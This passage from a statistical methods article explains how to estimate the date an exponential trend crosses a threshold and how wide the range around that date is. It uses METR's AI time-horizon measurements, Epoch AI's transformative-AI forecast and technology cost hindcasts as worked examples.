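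METR constructs the intervals by resampling families of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts. Resampling only the attempts would make the intervals too narrow, because a model tends to pass or fail all its attempts at a task. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts had been independent.

It would be a mistake to use 1/s_i² as the weight. The interval covers only measurement error, while σ_i must also include real differences between models. If those have a standard deviation of τ, the correct weight is

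w_i = 1/(s_i² + τ²).

With τ = 0.4, the value from the running example, the weights become much more equal:

| Model | s_i | Weight from measurement error alone | Weight with τ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.37 | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| o3 | 0.25 | 16.0 | 4.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.48 | 4.3 | 2.6 |

If models are weighted by measurement error alone, o3 gets 3.7 times as much weight as Mythos. Including the real scatter of models around the trend reduces that ratio to 1.8. With weights based only on measurement error, a perfectly measured model would have infinite weight, and the line would have to pass through it even if the model happened to be far better than others of its time.

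The choice of weights can move the crossing date by months. Suppose four of the five observations in the running example have measurement errors of 0.3, and the one from a year ago, which is 83% above the trend, has an error of 0.1. Weighting by measurement error alone gives that observation nine times the weight of each of the others and brings the crossing forward from 3.0 years to 2.35. Including τ = 0.4 in the weights moves it back to 2.88 years. The fit without τ also gives a standard error of 0.08 for the slope, when the real one is 0.17.

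Santos Silva and Tenreyro make the same point about trade. They argue that giving larger countries more weight because their data are better, as other economists had proposed, would be appropriate only if measurement error explained all the scatter around the gravity equation.

The forecaster can estimate τ by adjusting it until the weighted squared residuals add up to the number of observations minus two. In the five-point example, this happens at about 0.41. With so few points the estimate is very rough, but using it is much safer than setting τ to zero.

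Published intervals may also omit part of the measurement error. METR's intervals don't include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and they reflect little of the uncertainty about whether the fitted success curve has the right shape. The narrower interval for Mythos therefore doesn't show that METR measured Mythos better than it measured Opus 4.6.

### Noise in the task lengths

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve passes 50%. The task lengths are also estimates. Where possible, METR times several people on a task and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which it calls baselines. Nguyen and Fithian say that a task typically has about four attempts, and that 29% of the 228 tasks use a length supplied by an expert instead.

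In March 2026, METR measured the noise in baseline and estimated task lengths by comparing people who had completed the same task, and by comparing estimates with baselines where a task had both. The errors were roughly lognormal. A single baseline had a spread of 0.78, so 80% of baselines should be within a factor of 2.7 of the true length. An estimate had a spread of 1.05, so the corresponding factor is 3.8. The geometric mean of n independent baselines has a spread of 0.78/√n, which is 0.39 for four people. METR found no clear sign that the noise in a single baseline changes with task length, but the lengths in the suite still have unequal errors because some tasks have more baselines than others.

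Task length is the horizontal variable in METR's curve, so noise in the recorded lengths flattens the curve, just as errors in compute flatten a scaling law. The curve pivots around a point among the medium-length tasks. A strong model's 50% point is well beyond that, where the flattened curve is too high, so the curve falls to 50% at too long a task length. The longest recorded lengths also tend to be overestimates, like the highest estimates of compute, and there are no tasks over 30 hours to correct the curve from the other side.

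Because of this weak support, horizon estimates for the strongest models are sensitive to details that seem remote from those horizons. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the fitted curve became steeper and the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

METR's correction for the noise is called simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX. It can't remove the noise, so it adds more, observes what happens and works backwards:

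1. It multiplies each baselined length by a random lognormal factor with log variance λ·0.78²/n, and each estimated length by one with log variance λ·1.05². It leaves a group of very short tasks unchanged. It repeats this 200 times for each level λ.
2. It refits the success curves and calculates how much each horizon has changed.
3. It fits the rule: noised horizon / observed horizon = exp(β·λ), where β here is the sensitivity to noise.
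4. It sets λ = −1, which stands for no noise at all, and multiplies the observed horizon by exp(−β).

For Opus 4.6, this reduces the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, a cut of 36%. METR repeated the calculation with other success curves and with only the tasks it has kept private:

| Success curve for Opus 4.6 | Corrected horizon, all tasks | Corrected horizon, private tasks |
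|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 7h 38m (−36%) | 5h 20m (−26%) |
| Logistic, never above 99.5% success | 7h 4m (−37%) | 5h 9m (−26%) |
| Logistic, same slope for every model | 7h 51m (−6%) | 5h 36m (−3%) |
| Weibull | 6h 49m (−39%) | 5h 13m (−30%) |

The corrected horizons are much closer together than the originals, since the same-slope curve originally gave only about 8 hours 20 minutes. That agreement is encouraging, but all four rows depend on the assumption that a trend seen as noise is added continues smoothly as noise is removed. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain also had very different effects across simulations, leaving the horizon unchanged in some and raising it by 150% in others.

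METR guesses that noise inflates the 50% horizons of frontier models and that correcting for it would lower them by about 30%, though it can't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. It expects the correction to raise 80% horizons by about 20%, because they are more sensitive to long tasks whose lengths were underestimated. A cruder check, which caps every task at 8 hours, lowers recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. Noise made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5.

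Correcting only the newest models flattens the trend by lowering its end. If five yearly observations lay exactly on the running example's line, lowering the latest one by 36% would delay the forecast crossing by five months.

A separate reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), gives less reason to doubt the slope. This unreviewed forum post carries the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons and the trend. Doing so widened the horizons' intervals by 14%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, whereas METR's correction lowered them. A shared error as large as the spread between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would move the forecast date by about five months at four months per doubling. The doubling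 time itself could be affected if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had.

Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. According to the forum analysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, ignoring these differences makes 80% horizons about ten times too long but changes forecast dates by no more than about a year, because it shifts the whole trend. Its author warns that the analysis's intervals are too narrow because it treats human times as known. Nguyen and Fithian average over the differences and let the spread in difficulty depend on task length. Their model predicted held-out results better than METR-style curves on all twelve of their scores. But so did a simpler version without the varying spread, so the improvement probably came mostly from their other change, which lets difficulty rise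 unevenly with length.

METR has since extended its measurements to longer work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The November update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Harder tasks should help locate the point where strong models start to fail. But if METR has to estimate their lengths without timing anyone, and its estimates are no better than before, each length will have a spread of about 1.05, compared with 0.39 for a task that four people have completed.

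## Calculating a range for the crossing date

Forecasting a crossing means estimating a date from a known threshold, the reverse of the usual regression task of predicting a level from a date. Statisticians call this inverse prediction, or calibration when the aim is to interpret an instrument's reading. In *investr*, Greenwell and Schubert Kabban fit a line to a field test's readings on 32 water samples with known amounts of arsenic, then use it to estimate that a new reading of 3.0 corresponds to a true amount of 2.93 micrograms per millilitre.

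The formula t* = (ln T − a)/b does the same with dates. *A Dynamic Approach to Linear Statistical Calibration* (2014) traces this "classical" solution to Eisenhart in 1939 and describes an alternative that Krutchkoff proposed in 1967. Krutchkoff regressed the horizontal variable on the vertical one (here, the date on the logarithm of the level). For the five observations behind the running example, his method gives a crossing after 2.84 years instead of 3.0. It multiplies the distance from the average date to the crossing by R², so it always moves the estimate towards the middle of the data. That makes sense if the unknown date probably lies within the period the data cover, but a forecast crossing lies beyond it, so the classical formula is the better choice here.

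### The line and the next model

A range for the crossing date can describe either when the median trend crosses the threshold or when a single new model does. The median trend has one true crossing date, which more data can locate more precisely. A new model also has its own error, which no amount of past data removes. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban point out that the best estimate is the same in both cases, but the range is wider for a single observation.

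With a residual spread of 0.46 and independent errors, the approximate standard errors of the running example's date, in years, are:

| Data | Median trend | One new model |
|---|---|---|
| Five yearly observations | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 49 monthly observations over the same four years | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Line known exactly | 0 | 0.33 |

With five observations, most of the uncertainty is about where the line lies, but with 49, most of it is about how far a new model will fall from the line. The last column gives the dates at which the threshold would be a plausible value for one new model, not a range for the date of the first crossing.

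### The delta method

The delta method approximates t* by its response to small errors in a and b. Raising the level a by a small amount brings the date forward by that amount divided by b. Raising the slope by a small amount brings it forward by t*/b times that amount. The variance of the date is then approximately

Var(t*) ≈ [Var(a) + 2·t*·Cov(a, b) + t*²·Var(b)] / b².

The expression in brackets is the variance of the line's height at t*. The standard error of the date is therefore the standard error of that height divided by the slope. For one new model, the forecaster adds σ² inside the brackets.

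The covariance is easy to forget, but leaving it out of the running example would reduce the standard error from 0.55 to 0.41 years. Time in the example starts from today, at the end of the data, so a line that is too steep is usually also too high today. The covariance is therefore positive, and both errors make the crossing look too early. In units of σ², the three terms are 0.6, 1.2 and 0.9, and the covariance term is the largest, at 1.2. Measuring time from the average date is the safest way to do the calculation by hand, because it makes the covariance zero.

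To get a 95% interval, the forecaster multiplies the standard error by a value q from Student's t-distribution. Five observations leave three degrees of freedom, so q is 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96, and the interval runs from 1.25 to 4.75 years.

The delta method's interval extends equally far in both directions, which is wrong for a crossing date. Suppose the distance to the threshold is known exactly and only the slope is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.2. A 95% interval for the slope is 1.386 ± 0.392, or 0.994 to 1.778. Dividing the distance of 4.159 by each end gives 4.18 and 2.34 years. This range extends 1.18 years after the estimate of 3.00 years but only 0.66 years before it. The delta method gives 2.15 to 3.85 years, so both of its ends are too early.

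The asymmetry comes from dividing the remaining distance to the threshold by the slope. A slope 0.4 a year lower than expected delays the crossing by more than a slope 0.4 higher brings it forward, because the delay keeps growing as the slope approaches zero.

### Fieller's interval

Fieller's method avoids the approximation. It tests every possible date t and keeps those at which the line's height is statistically compatible with the threshold:

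(a + b·t − ln T)² ≤ q²·[Var(a) + 2·t·Cov(a, b) + t²·Var(b)].

This is a quadratic inequality in t. If the errors are normal with constant spread, its solution contains the true crossing date in exactly the stated share of repeated samples. The end points are

t = t̄ + [(t* − t̄) ± (q·σ/b)·√((1 − g)/n + (t* − t̄)²/S)] / (1 − g),

where g = q²·Var(b)/b², and σ stands for the estimated residual spread. For one new model, 1 + 1/n replaces 1/n. Setting g to zero gives the delta method.

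In the running example, q·σ/b is 1.065 and g is 0.113, so the median trend's range is

−2 + (5 ± 1.74)/0.887 = 1.67 to 5.60 years.

| 95% range, in years from today | Median trend | One new model |
|---|---|---|
| Delta method | 1.25 to 4.75 | 0.95 to 5.05 |
| Fieller's method | 1.67 to 5.60 | 1.37 to 5.91 |

With Fieller's formula, the median trend's range ends ten months later than with the delta method. Using q = 1.96 instead of 3.18 in Fieller's formula would give a range of 2.1 to 4.3 years, a bigger mistake than using the delta method with q = 3.18.

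The forecaster can also read this interval from a chart by drawing the fitted line with its confidence band, adding a horizontal line at the threshold, and noting where that line enters and leaves the band. Far from the data, the band's upper edge rises at b + q·SE(b) a year and its lower edge at b − q·SE(b), where SE(b) is the standard error of the slope. Because the lower edge rises more slowly, the range extends further into the future than towards the present.

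*Centered Isotonic Regression* (2017) compares the two approaches for drug dose-response studies. Dividing the band's width by the local slope corresponds to the delta method. Reading the range directly off the band generally gives a more conservative result, but the range may not be finite.

The choice of method matters little when the slope is well determined. For the arsenic reading, Greenwell and Schubert Kabban's 90% intervals were 2.6035 to 3.2587 by Fieller's method and 2.6040 to 3.2589 by the delta method. Their reading was also within the range of the data, whereas a forecast extends beyond it.

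### When the range has no end

If b is smaller than q·SE(b), then g is greater than 1 and the band's lower edge eventually slopes downwards, so it may never reach a threshold far above the data. g is greater than 1 exactly when a test at the same confidence level can't distinguish the slope from zero. The data are then compatible with no growth, and therefore with the threshold never being reached.

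In the running example, the slope is 9.4 standard errors above zero, so the range is finite. If every residual were three times as large, the slope would be 3.15 standard errors above zero, just under the 3.18 required for a finite range. Fieller's set would then contain every date from about three months from now onwards, as well as all dates more than several centuries ago. The past dates come from lines that slope very slightly downwards, which would have been at the threshold long ago. A forecaster who knows that the quantity hasn't yet reached the threshold can ignore those dates, but still can't put an upper limit on the crossing date.

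*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) uses a drawing to show that three kinds of result are possible. The drawing represents a ratio's estimated denominator and numerator, here the fitted trend's slope and the distance to the threshold, as a point, and their joint uncertainty as an ellipse around it. The possible ratios are the slopes of all lines through the origin that meet the ellipse. If the ellipse does not reach the vertical axis, where the denominator is zero, the range is finite. If it crosses that axis but does not contain the origin, the range consists of two unbounded pieces. If it contains the origin, no date can be excluded.

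There are proofs that any method that always gives a finite range for a ratio can miss the true value far more often than its stated error rate, so an unbounded range is not necessarily a failure of the method. The delta method always gives a finite range. If the residuals were three times as large, it would give −2.3 to 8.2 years, which would seem to rule out all later dates even though the data do not.

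For errors that are not normal, they suggest a cautious alternative that finds separate intervals for the distance and the slope, then divides the distance interval by the slope interval. If each interval has 97.5% coverage, the result has at least 95%. In the running example this gives 1.3 to 7.3 years, considerably wider than Fieller's range. The method is mainly useful when the forecaster trusts the two separate intervals but doesn't know how their errors are related.

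### Why the mean date may not exist

A normal distribution for the slope always gives some probability to slopes near zero, however small. Let D be the distance to the threshold. The crossing date is D/b, and the mean date includes the integral

∫ (D/b)·f(b) db,

where f is the probability density of the slope. Near zero, f is roughly constant at f(0), so slopes between ε and δ contribute about D·f(0)·ln(δ/ε). This grows without limit as ε approaches zero. Negative slopes cause a similar problem with the opposite sign, because the formula assigns them dates in the past. The positive and negative parts are both infinite, so the mean is undefined. If a forecaster instead counts a falling trend as never crossing, the mean date is infinite.

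The median crossing date avoids this problem because a steeper slope always means an earlier crossing, and if the slope is zero or below, the crossing counts as later than any date. The median date is therefore the one given by the median slope, or 3.0 years in the running example.

How much this matters in practice depends on how many standard errors the slope is from zero. With a standard error of 0.2, zero is almost seven standard errors away, and a simulation of 10,000 draws would give a mean of about 3.07 years with no sign of trouble. With a standard error of 0.5, zero is 2.8 standard errors away, and about one such simulation in six would include a slope between zero and 0.001. That draw gives a date more than 4,000 years away and raises the mean of all 10,000 by at least 0.4 years, so two people running the same program could get quite different means.

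A lognormal distribution for the slope would rule out zero and negative values. The mean date is then exp(s²/2) times the median, where s is the standard deviation of ln b. For s = 0.36, roughly the same relative uncertainty as a standard error of 0.5, the mean is 3.2 years. This finite mean depends on assuming growth is certain to continue, which the data may not support.

### Simulating the date

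Most published forecasts combine several sources of uncertainty, and no simple formula covers them all. The forecaster can simulate the date instead:

1. Draw a possible line. One way is to draw a and b from their estimated joint distribution. Another is to resample the observations with replacement and refit the line, which is called bootstrapping.
2. Add the errors that the chosen event requires. The median trend needs none. The first model to cross needs a schedule of releases and an error for each model, and if shocks accumulate, the simulation must carry each one forward.
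3. Solve for the date at which the event happens in that draw.
4. If the event never happens, record the result as "never" and keep it.
5. Repeat thousands of times, sort the dates with "never" at the end, and report quantiles along with the share that never cross.

Drawing a and b separately in the first step would discard their covariance, which would have the same effect as omitting it from the delta method. Resampling a very small sample can produce a dataset that no line can be fitted to. With five observations, one resample in 625 contains the same observation five times.

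In the second step, scatter between models moves both ends of the range earlier, the late end by more than the early end. The first model to cross the threshold does so before its draw's median trend, and this lead is longest in the draws with the flattest lines, which tend to cross last.

The fourth step is where a simulation can most easily go wrong. Suppose that the distance is known but the slope has a standard error of 1.0, so that 8.3% of draws have a zero or falling trend:

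| Quantile of the crossing date | All draws kept | Non-crossing draws discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.56 years | 1.53 years |
| 50% | 3.0 years | 2.8 years |
| 90% | 39.7 years | 9.2 years |
| 95% | never | 16.4 years |

Discarding the draws that never cross produces a range that assumes the crossing will happen. This moves the median by only about two months but the 90% date by three decades. The same thing happens if a program searches only up to some final year and drops the draws that haven't crossed by then.

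Leaving negative dates in the list is another mistake. The formula D/b gives a date in the past for every falling trend, so a program that sorts the dates without checking their sign treats those draws as the earliest crossings. In this example, that would make the median 2.6 years.

A bootstrap that applies the formula to every draw and reports a finite range has the weakness that von Luxburg and Franz describe. If a draw can instead give "never" as its result, the simulated range can have no upper limit.

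### METR's one-month forecast

Kwa and colleagues used such a simulation to estimate when AI systems will complete month-long software tasks. Their data come from 170 tasks: 97 software tasks that take people from a minute to about 30 hours, seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each, and 66 single-step actions of up to 30 seconds. They needed the shortest tasks because early models failed almost everything else. GPT-3, for example, scored zero on both sets of longer tasks, so it would have had no measurable horizon without the short ones.

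The success curve that they fitted for each model is logistic:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(ln h − ln ℓ))).

Here ℓ is the time a task takes people, h is the model's time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When ℓ equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. Each task in a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n so that large families don't dominate. The trend line uses about a dozen frontier models.

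Each draw of the three-level bootstrap resamples task families, tasks and attempts, then refits every model's curve and the trend line. METR uses the same resampling to calculate intervals for single models. Within a draw, all the models share the same resampled tasks, so errors that affect them together remain correlated. Such errors are substantial, since the correlation between two models' success rates across tasks averages 0.71, and 0.38 after allowing for task length.

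This bootstrap produced the 95% interval of 166 to 240 days around the 207-day doubling time. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, was about eight doublings short of a one-month horizon. Eight doublings would take 4.5 years at 207 days each, which puts the crossing in mid-2029. They would take 3.6 years at 166 days each and 5.3 years at 240, which gives a range of mid-2028 to early 2030.

This interval extends slightly further on the early side than on the late side, unlike the one in the running example. The date is proportional to the doubling time, so its distribution has the same shape as the doubling time's bootstrap distribution. A symmetric distribution of slopes would produce a long late tail, but the resampled slopes were skewed towards faster growth. The slope is also about ten standard errors above zero, so draws that never cross the threshold are not a concern here.

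The three levels cover the limited number of tasks and attempts, but not the choice of models or the method of analysis. Kwa and colleagues added these in a sensitivity analysis. For each source of noise, they applied 10,000 random perturbations and recorded the one-month date each time. They resampled the tasks, attempts and models, tried ten combinations of task weighting and regularisation (which constrains the fitted curves), and multiplied every task length by a random factor to simulate noise in the human times.

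They state the resulting range in three ways:

| Place in the paper | Range for a one-month horizon | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Late 2028 to early 2031 | An extrapolation of the trend, with no stated probability |
| Section on extrapolation | About two years wide, centred on mid-2029 | An 80% interval from the sensitivity analysis |
| Discussion | Mid-2028 to mid-2030 | An 80% interval, if the trend continues and extends to real tasks |

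The last two agree, but the range in the introduction is centred about half a year later and may come from an earlier version of the analysis. Anyone citing the forecast should use the 80% interval and state its probability.

Kwa and colleagues say the interval leaves out most of their uncertainty, because it assumes that growth won't change and that results on their tasks carry over to other work. They had little confidence in the earlier date from the 2024 and 2025 models alone, because there were only seven of them. Models released since then have moved the one-month date earlier.

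Changing the definition of a horizon can move the date as much as all the noise in the sensitivity analysis. Horizons at 80% reliability are about five times shorter than those at 50%, so at the same doubling time, a one-month horizon would come 1.3 years later at 80% than at 50%. Kwa and colleagues also found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues in its code. Most of the task lengths are contractor times. If a "month" meant a month of a maintainer's work, and that ratio held for long tasks, the threshold would be 2.3 to 4.2 doublings higher and the date 1.3 to 2.4 years later.

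### When the threshold is uncertain

So far T has been a known number, as it is when a law sets the threshold. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will have some effect on the world has to guess which level of compute or time horizon will produce that effect, and this guess also needs a distribution.

Suppose that ln T is normal with standard deviation s_T, and that the line is known. The date is linear in ln T, so it is also normal, with standard deviation

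s_T / b.

If s_T = 1 in the running example, which means that T is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction, the date has a standard deviation of 0.72 years. Its 95% range is 1.6 to 4.4 years. This range is symmetric because the uncertainty is in the numerator of the formula. If the line is uncertain too, and the two uncertainties are independent, the delta method adds their variances:

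Var(t*) ≈ [Var(line at t*) + s_T²] / b².

A slope standard error of 0.2 alone contributes 0.43 years of uncertainty in the crossing date. Combined with the uncertainty in the threshold, the total is 0.84 years. In a simulation, the forecaster includes the threshold's uncertainty by drawing a new threshold T in each run.

The faster the trend, the less an error in the threshold T changes the crossing date. When b is 1.386 a year, a tenfold error in T moves the date by 1.7 years. At the solar-module rate of 0.121 a year, the same error would move it by 19 years.

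A wide distribution for T may include levels that the quantity has already passed. If the expected effect hasn't happened, the threshold isn't at any of those levels, and the forecaster should remove them and rescale the rest. With s_T = 4.6, or a factor of 100, 18% of the distribution in the running example lies below today's level, and removing it moves the median crossing date from 3.0 to 3.8 years. This is legitimate because the forecaster has observed that the effect hasn't happened yet, whereas discarding draws that never cross assumes that a crossing will happen.

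Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a 2023 forecast of transformative AI, used such a distribution. Transformative AI means AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains how Epoch AI translated that idea into a number of operations.

Epoch AI's approach assumes that an AI whose work can't be distinguished from a human's is as competent as the human. For scientific writing, Epoch AI estimates how much text a judge must read to be 90% sure that an AI wrote it. A scaling law for language models gives this amount for a perfect judge as a function of training compute. Human judges need more text, so Epoch AI multiplies the amount by a "slowdown factor". It then chooses how much text the AI must produce without being detected, such as the length of an average scientific paper, and calculates the training compute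 required.

Epoch AI estimated percentiles for the slowdown factor and the required length, which together give a lognormal distribution of required compute. It then updated this distribution on the fact that no training run, the largest of which used around 10^25 operations, had yet produced transformative AI. Epoch AI treats the requirement as an upper bound because AI might transform science without imitating human papers, or transform society by some other route.

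The date also depends on algorithms, spending and hardware. Better algorithms lower the requirement while available compute rises, so the two rates add in the denominator:

t* = (ln T₀ − a) / (g + r).

Here T₀ is today's requirement, a is the logarithm of today's compute, g is the yearly log growth of compute, and r is the yearly log rate at which algorithms reduce the requirement. Epoch AI's starting value for r was 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 0.92 in natural logs. If compute also grew fivefold a year, g + r would be 2.53, and a tenfold error in the requirement would move the date by only 11 months.

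The forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. A lognormal threshold and steady growth can't explain those figures, because they would make the date normally distributed, and a normal distribution with the same 10% and 50% points would reach 79% around 2038. The forecast's later dates probably reflect the limits that Epoch AI placed on its projections, including caps on algorithmic progress and on the share of world output that developers could spend on a training run. As growth slows, g + r approaches zero, and an uncertain threshold produces a long tail of draws that cross very late or never.

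Epoch AI kept that tail, the 21% of the distribution without a crossing by 2100, in its forecast. Discarding it would have raised the chance of a crossing by 2033 from 50% to 63%. Transformative AI did not arrive by the end of 2025, and rescaling the original forecast for that alone lowers the chance by 2033 from 50% to 44%. A proper update would also use later changes in compute and algorithms. Convergence Analysis tried other values for the slowdown factor and the required length and found the forecast fairly sensitive to both.

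## Errors that accumulate or are shared

Most of the ranges so far assume that each error affects only one observation. But a breakthrough or a setback may raise or lower every later value, which makes distant dates much less certain. A flaw in the measuring method may move all the observations at once, which shifts the forecast date by a fixed amount and does not show up in the residuals.

### A fixed trend or a random walk

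In a fixed trend, ln y_t = a + b·t + e_t, and this year's error has no effect on next year's value. In a random walk with drift, each year's value starts from the previous year's:

ln y_t = ln y_{t−1} + b + n_t.

Here b is the drift and n_t is the year's shock. Adding up the changes since year zero gives

ln y_t = ln y_0 + b·t + n_1 + n_2 + … + n_t.

Both models give the same straight line without noise, but noise adds a single error at each date to the fixed trend and the sum of every shock so far to the random walk. The fixed trend is the better description when one developer happens to have an unusually good training run. If a developer instead finds a better training method and others copy it, the random walk fits better because later models keep the gain.

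A forecaster who assumes a fixed trend reads the future value off the fitted line. A forecaster who assumes a random walk starts from the latest observation and adds the average past change for each year ahead:

forecast of ln y_{t+τ} = ln y_t + b̂·τ, where b̂ = (ln y_t − ln y_{t−m})/m.

The average of m changes depends only on the first and last values, because the values in between cancel. For the five observations behind the running example, the drift is 1.34 and the forecast starts from the observed 172 instead of the fitted 256, so the crossing comes after 3.4 years instead of 3.0. The value from a year ago, 83% above the fitted line, does not affect this forecast.

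Now suppose that every observation lies exactly on the running example's line except the latest, which is 0.5 too high in logs. Without that strong result, every date in this table would be 3.00 years:

| Source of the slope and level | Fixed trend | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | 3.00 | 2.64 |
| Estimated from 21 yearly observations | 2.92 | 2.59 |
| Estimated from 5 yearly observations | 2.60 | 2.42 |

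If the trend is fixed and known, the strong latest result is luck that later models won't share, so the forecast crossing date doesn't move. In a random walk, all later models keep the gain, which brings the crossing forward by at least 0.36 years. The two forecasts differ less when there are few observations, because a high final value then also makes the fitted line steeper.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was a strong result of this sort. Kwa and colleagues measured its time horizon at about 110 minutes, above their long-run trend (p = 0.006). Reaching a one-month horizon from there takes 6.5 more doublings, which at 207 days each puts the crossing at the end of 2028 instead of mid-2029.

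Kwa and colleagues suggest that the trend may have become steeper. In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors wrote for METR that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, whereas a 207-day doubling time implies growth of 2.5 times. The gap is hard to explain as a temporary error. It could be a lasting shock, which would bring the forecast date for a one-month horizon forward by nearly nine months and leave the doubling time at 207 days, or a steeper slope, with a doubling time of about three and a half months. Nine months of data is too little to tell which.

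### Choosing between them

The correlation between neighbouring yearly changes can help distinguish temporary errors from ones that accumulate. If errors are temporary and independent, a value that is too high raises one change and lowers the next, so the correlation is −0.5. In a random walk, it is zero. The changes in the running example are 1.79, 0.98, 2.20 and 0.39, which alternate as they would around a fixed trend, but four changes are too few to tell which kind of error is present.

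Even longer series often don't settle whether shocks accumulate. Farmer and Lafond call most of their cost series much too short for the standard tests. They chose the random walk partly because it forecast better than several alternatives, especially over short periods. Lafond and colleagues informally checked the relation between cost and cumulative production. In about half the cases, the residuals from a fit to the levels were so strongly correlated over time that the relation could have been spurious. Tests also generally suggested that cost drifted away from the fitted relation without returning, as it would if shocks accumulated.

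Starting from the latest observation is the safer choice for a forecaster who doesn't know whether errors are temporary or accumulate. Suppose the slope is known and σ = 0.5. If errors are temporary, starting from the latest observation raises the standard deviation of the forecast error from 0.5 to 0.71, however far ahead the forecast goes. If yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.5 accumulate, a line drawn nine years ago and never revised is typically off by 1.5 today, which is more than a year of growth.

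A forecast can start between the value that earlier data predicted and the latest measurement. Suppose the true value follows a random walk whose yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5, and each measurement has a temporary error with a standard deviation of 0.3. In a long series, the best starting point is 78% of the way from the predicted value to the latest measurement. If that measurement is 0.5 closer to the threshold than predicted, the forecast crossing moves 0.28 years earlier, compared with 0.36 years if the forecast starts from the measurement itself.

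The random walk also needs a series that tracks the same quantity over time, such as the performance of the best model in each half-year. A list of all releases mixes strong and weak models from different developers. If the forecaster treats the differences between them as shocks, the forecast range will be far too wide.

### The forecast-error formula

Farmer and Lafond derived the size of the error for a random-walk forecast. Let κ be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. Subtracting the forecast from the actual value τ years ahead leaves

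error = τ·(b − b̂) + n_{t+1} + … + n_{t+τ}.

The estimated drift b̂ is the average of m past changes, each with variance κ², so its own variance is κ²/m. The formula multiplies its error by τ, which makes the contribution to the variance κ²·τ²/m. The τ future shocks contribute κ²·τ. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two parts add:

variance of the error = κ²·(τ + τ²/m).

The running example has κ = 0.5, six past changes and a forecast three years ahead, so the expression in brackets is 3 + 9/6 = 4.5. The standard deviation is 0.5·√4.5 = 1.06 in logs. Dividing by the slope of 1.386 gives an uncertainty of about 0.77 years in the date.

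The τ term would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. More history reduces only the τ²/m term. With twelve past changes instead of six, the uncertainty in the date falls from 0.77 to 0.70 years, and with unlimited history it falls to 0.62. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as many years ahead as the data go back. The error grows roughly with the square root of the distance for shorter forecasts and almost in proportion to the distance for much longer ones.

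A fixed trend fitted to the same seven observations has errors that grow more slowly:

| Years ahead | Fixed trend with σ = 0.5 | Random walk with κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 2.58 |

One year ahead, the random walk has the smaller error because it starts exactly from the latest value. The comparison sets both σ and κ to 0.5, but σ measures scatter around a fixed trend, while κ measures yearly shocks that last. On a fixed trend with σ = 0.5, yearly changes have a standard deviation of 0.71. A forecaster who mistook those changes for lasting shocks would make the three-year range almost twice as wide as it should be.

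The forecaster usually has to estimate κ too. If the shocks are normal, the squared estimate follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. Dividing a normal error by an estimated spread of this kind gives Student's t-distribution:

error / (κ̂·√(τ + τ²/m)) ~ t with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

Six changes leave five degrees of freedom, so a 95% range extends 2.57 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96. This widens the range for the level three years ahead from a factor of 8 either way to a factor of 15, and the delta-method range for the date from about ±1.5 years to about ±2.0.

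### Shocks that take more than a year

Shocks may also take time to have their full effect. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by letting part of each year's shock reappear in the next year's change:

ln y_t − ln y_{t−1} = b + v_t + θ·v_{t−1}.

With θ = 0.63, a shock that raises the level by 0.10 this year raises it by another 0.063 next year. Setting θ to 0 gives the ordinary random walk, while setting it to −1 cancels each shock after a year, which leaves a fixed trend with temporary errors.

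The forecaster still makes the prediction in the same way, but its error has the variance

κ²/(1 + θ²) · [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)·(τ + τ²/m)],

where κ is still the standard deviation of the yearly changes. For long forecasts from long records, Lafond and colleagues simplify this to the original variance multiplied by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). That factor is 1.9 for θ = 0.63. In the running example, with its short record, the full formula raises the log error from 1.06 to 1.32 and the uncertainty in the date from 0.77 to 0.95 years.

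Some of this correlation may come from how people record costs. A yearly figure is often an average over the year, and averaging a random walk this way makes successive changes positively correlated.

### Hindcasts for 53 technologies

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond collected cost data for 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy, consumer goods and food. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each year in each series, they estimated the drift and the shock spread from the last five changes and forecast every later year in the data. This gave 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead.

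They divided each error by that technology's estimated shock spread so that they could average errors for transistors and milk together. The average squared errors grew with distance roughly as τ + τ²/m predicts, but without autocorrelation the formula predicted only about half their size. With autocorrelation included (θ = 0.63), the predictions matched well at most distances, although errors one and two years ahead were still somewhat larger than predicted.

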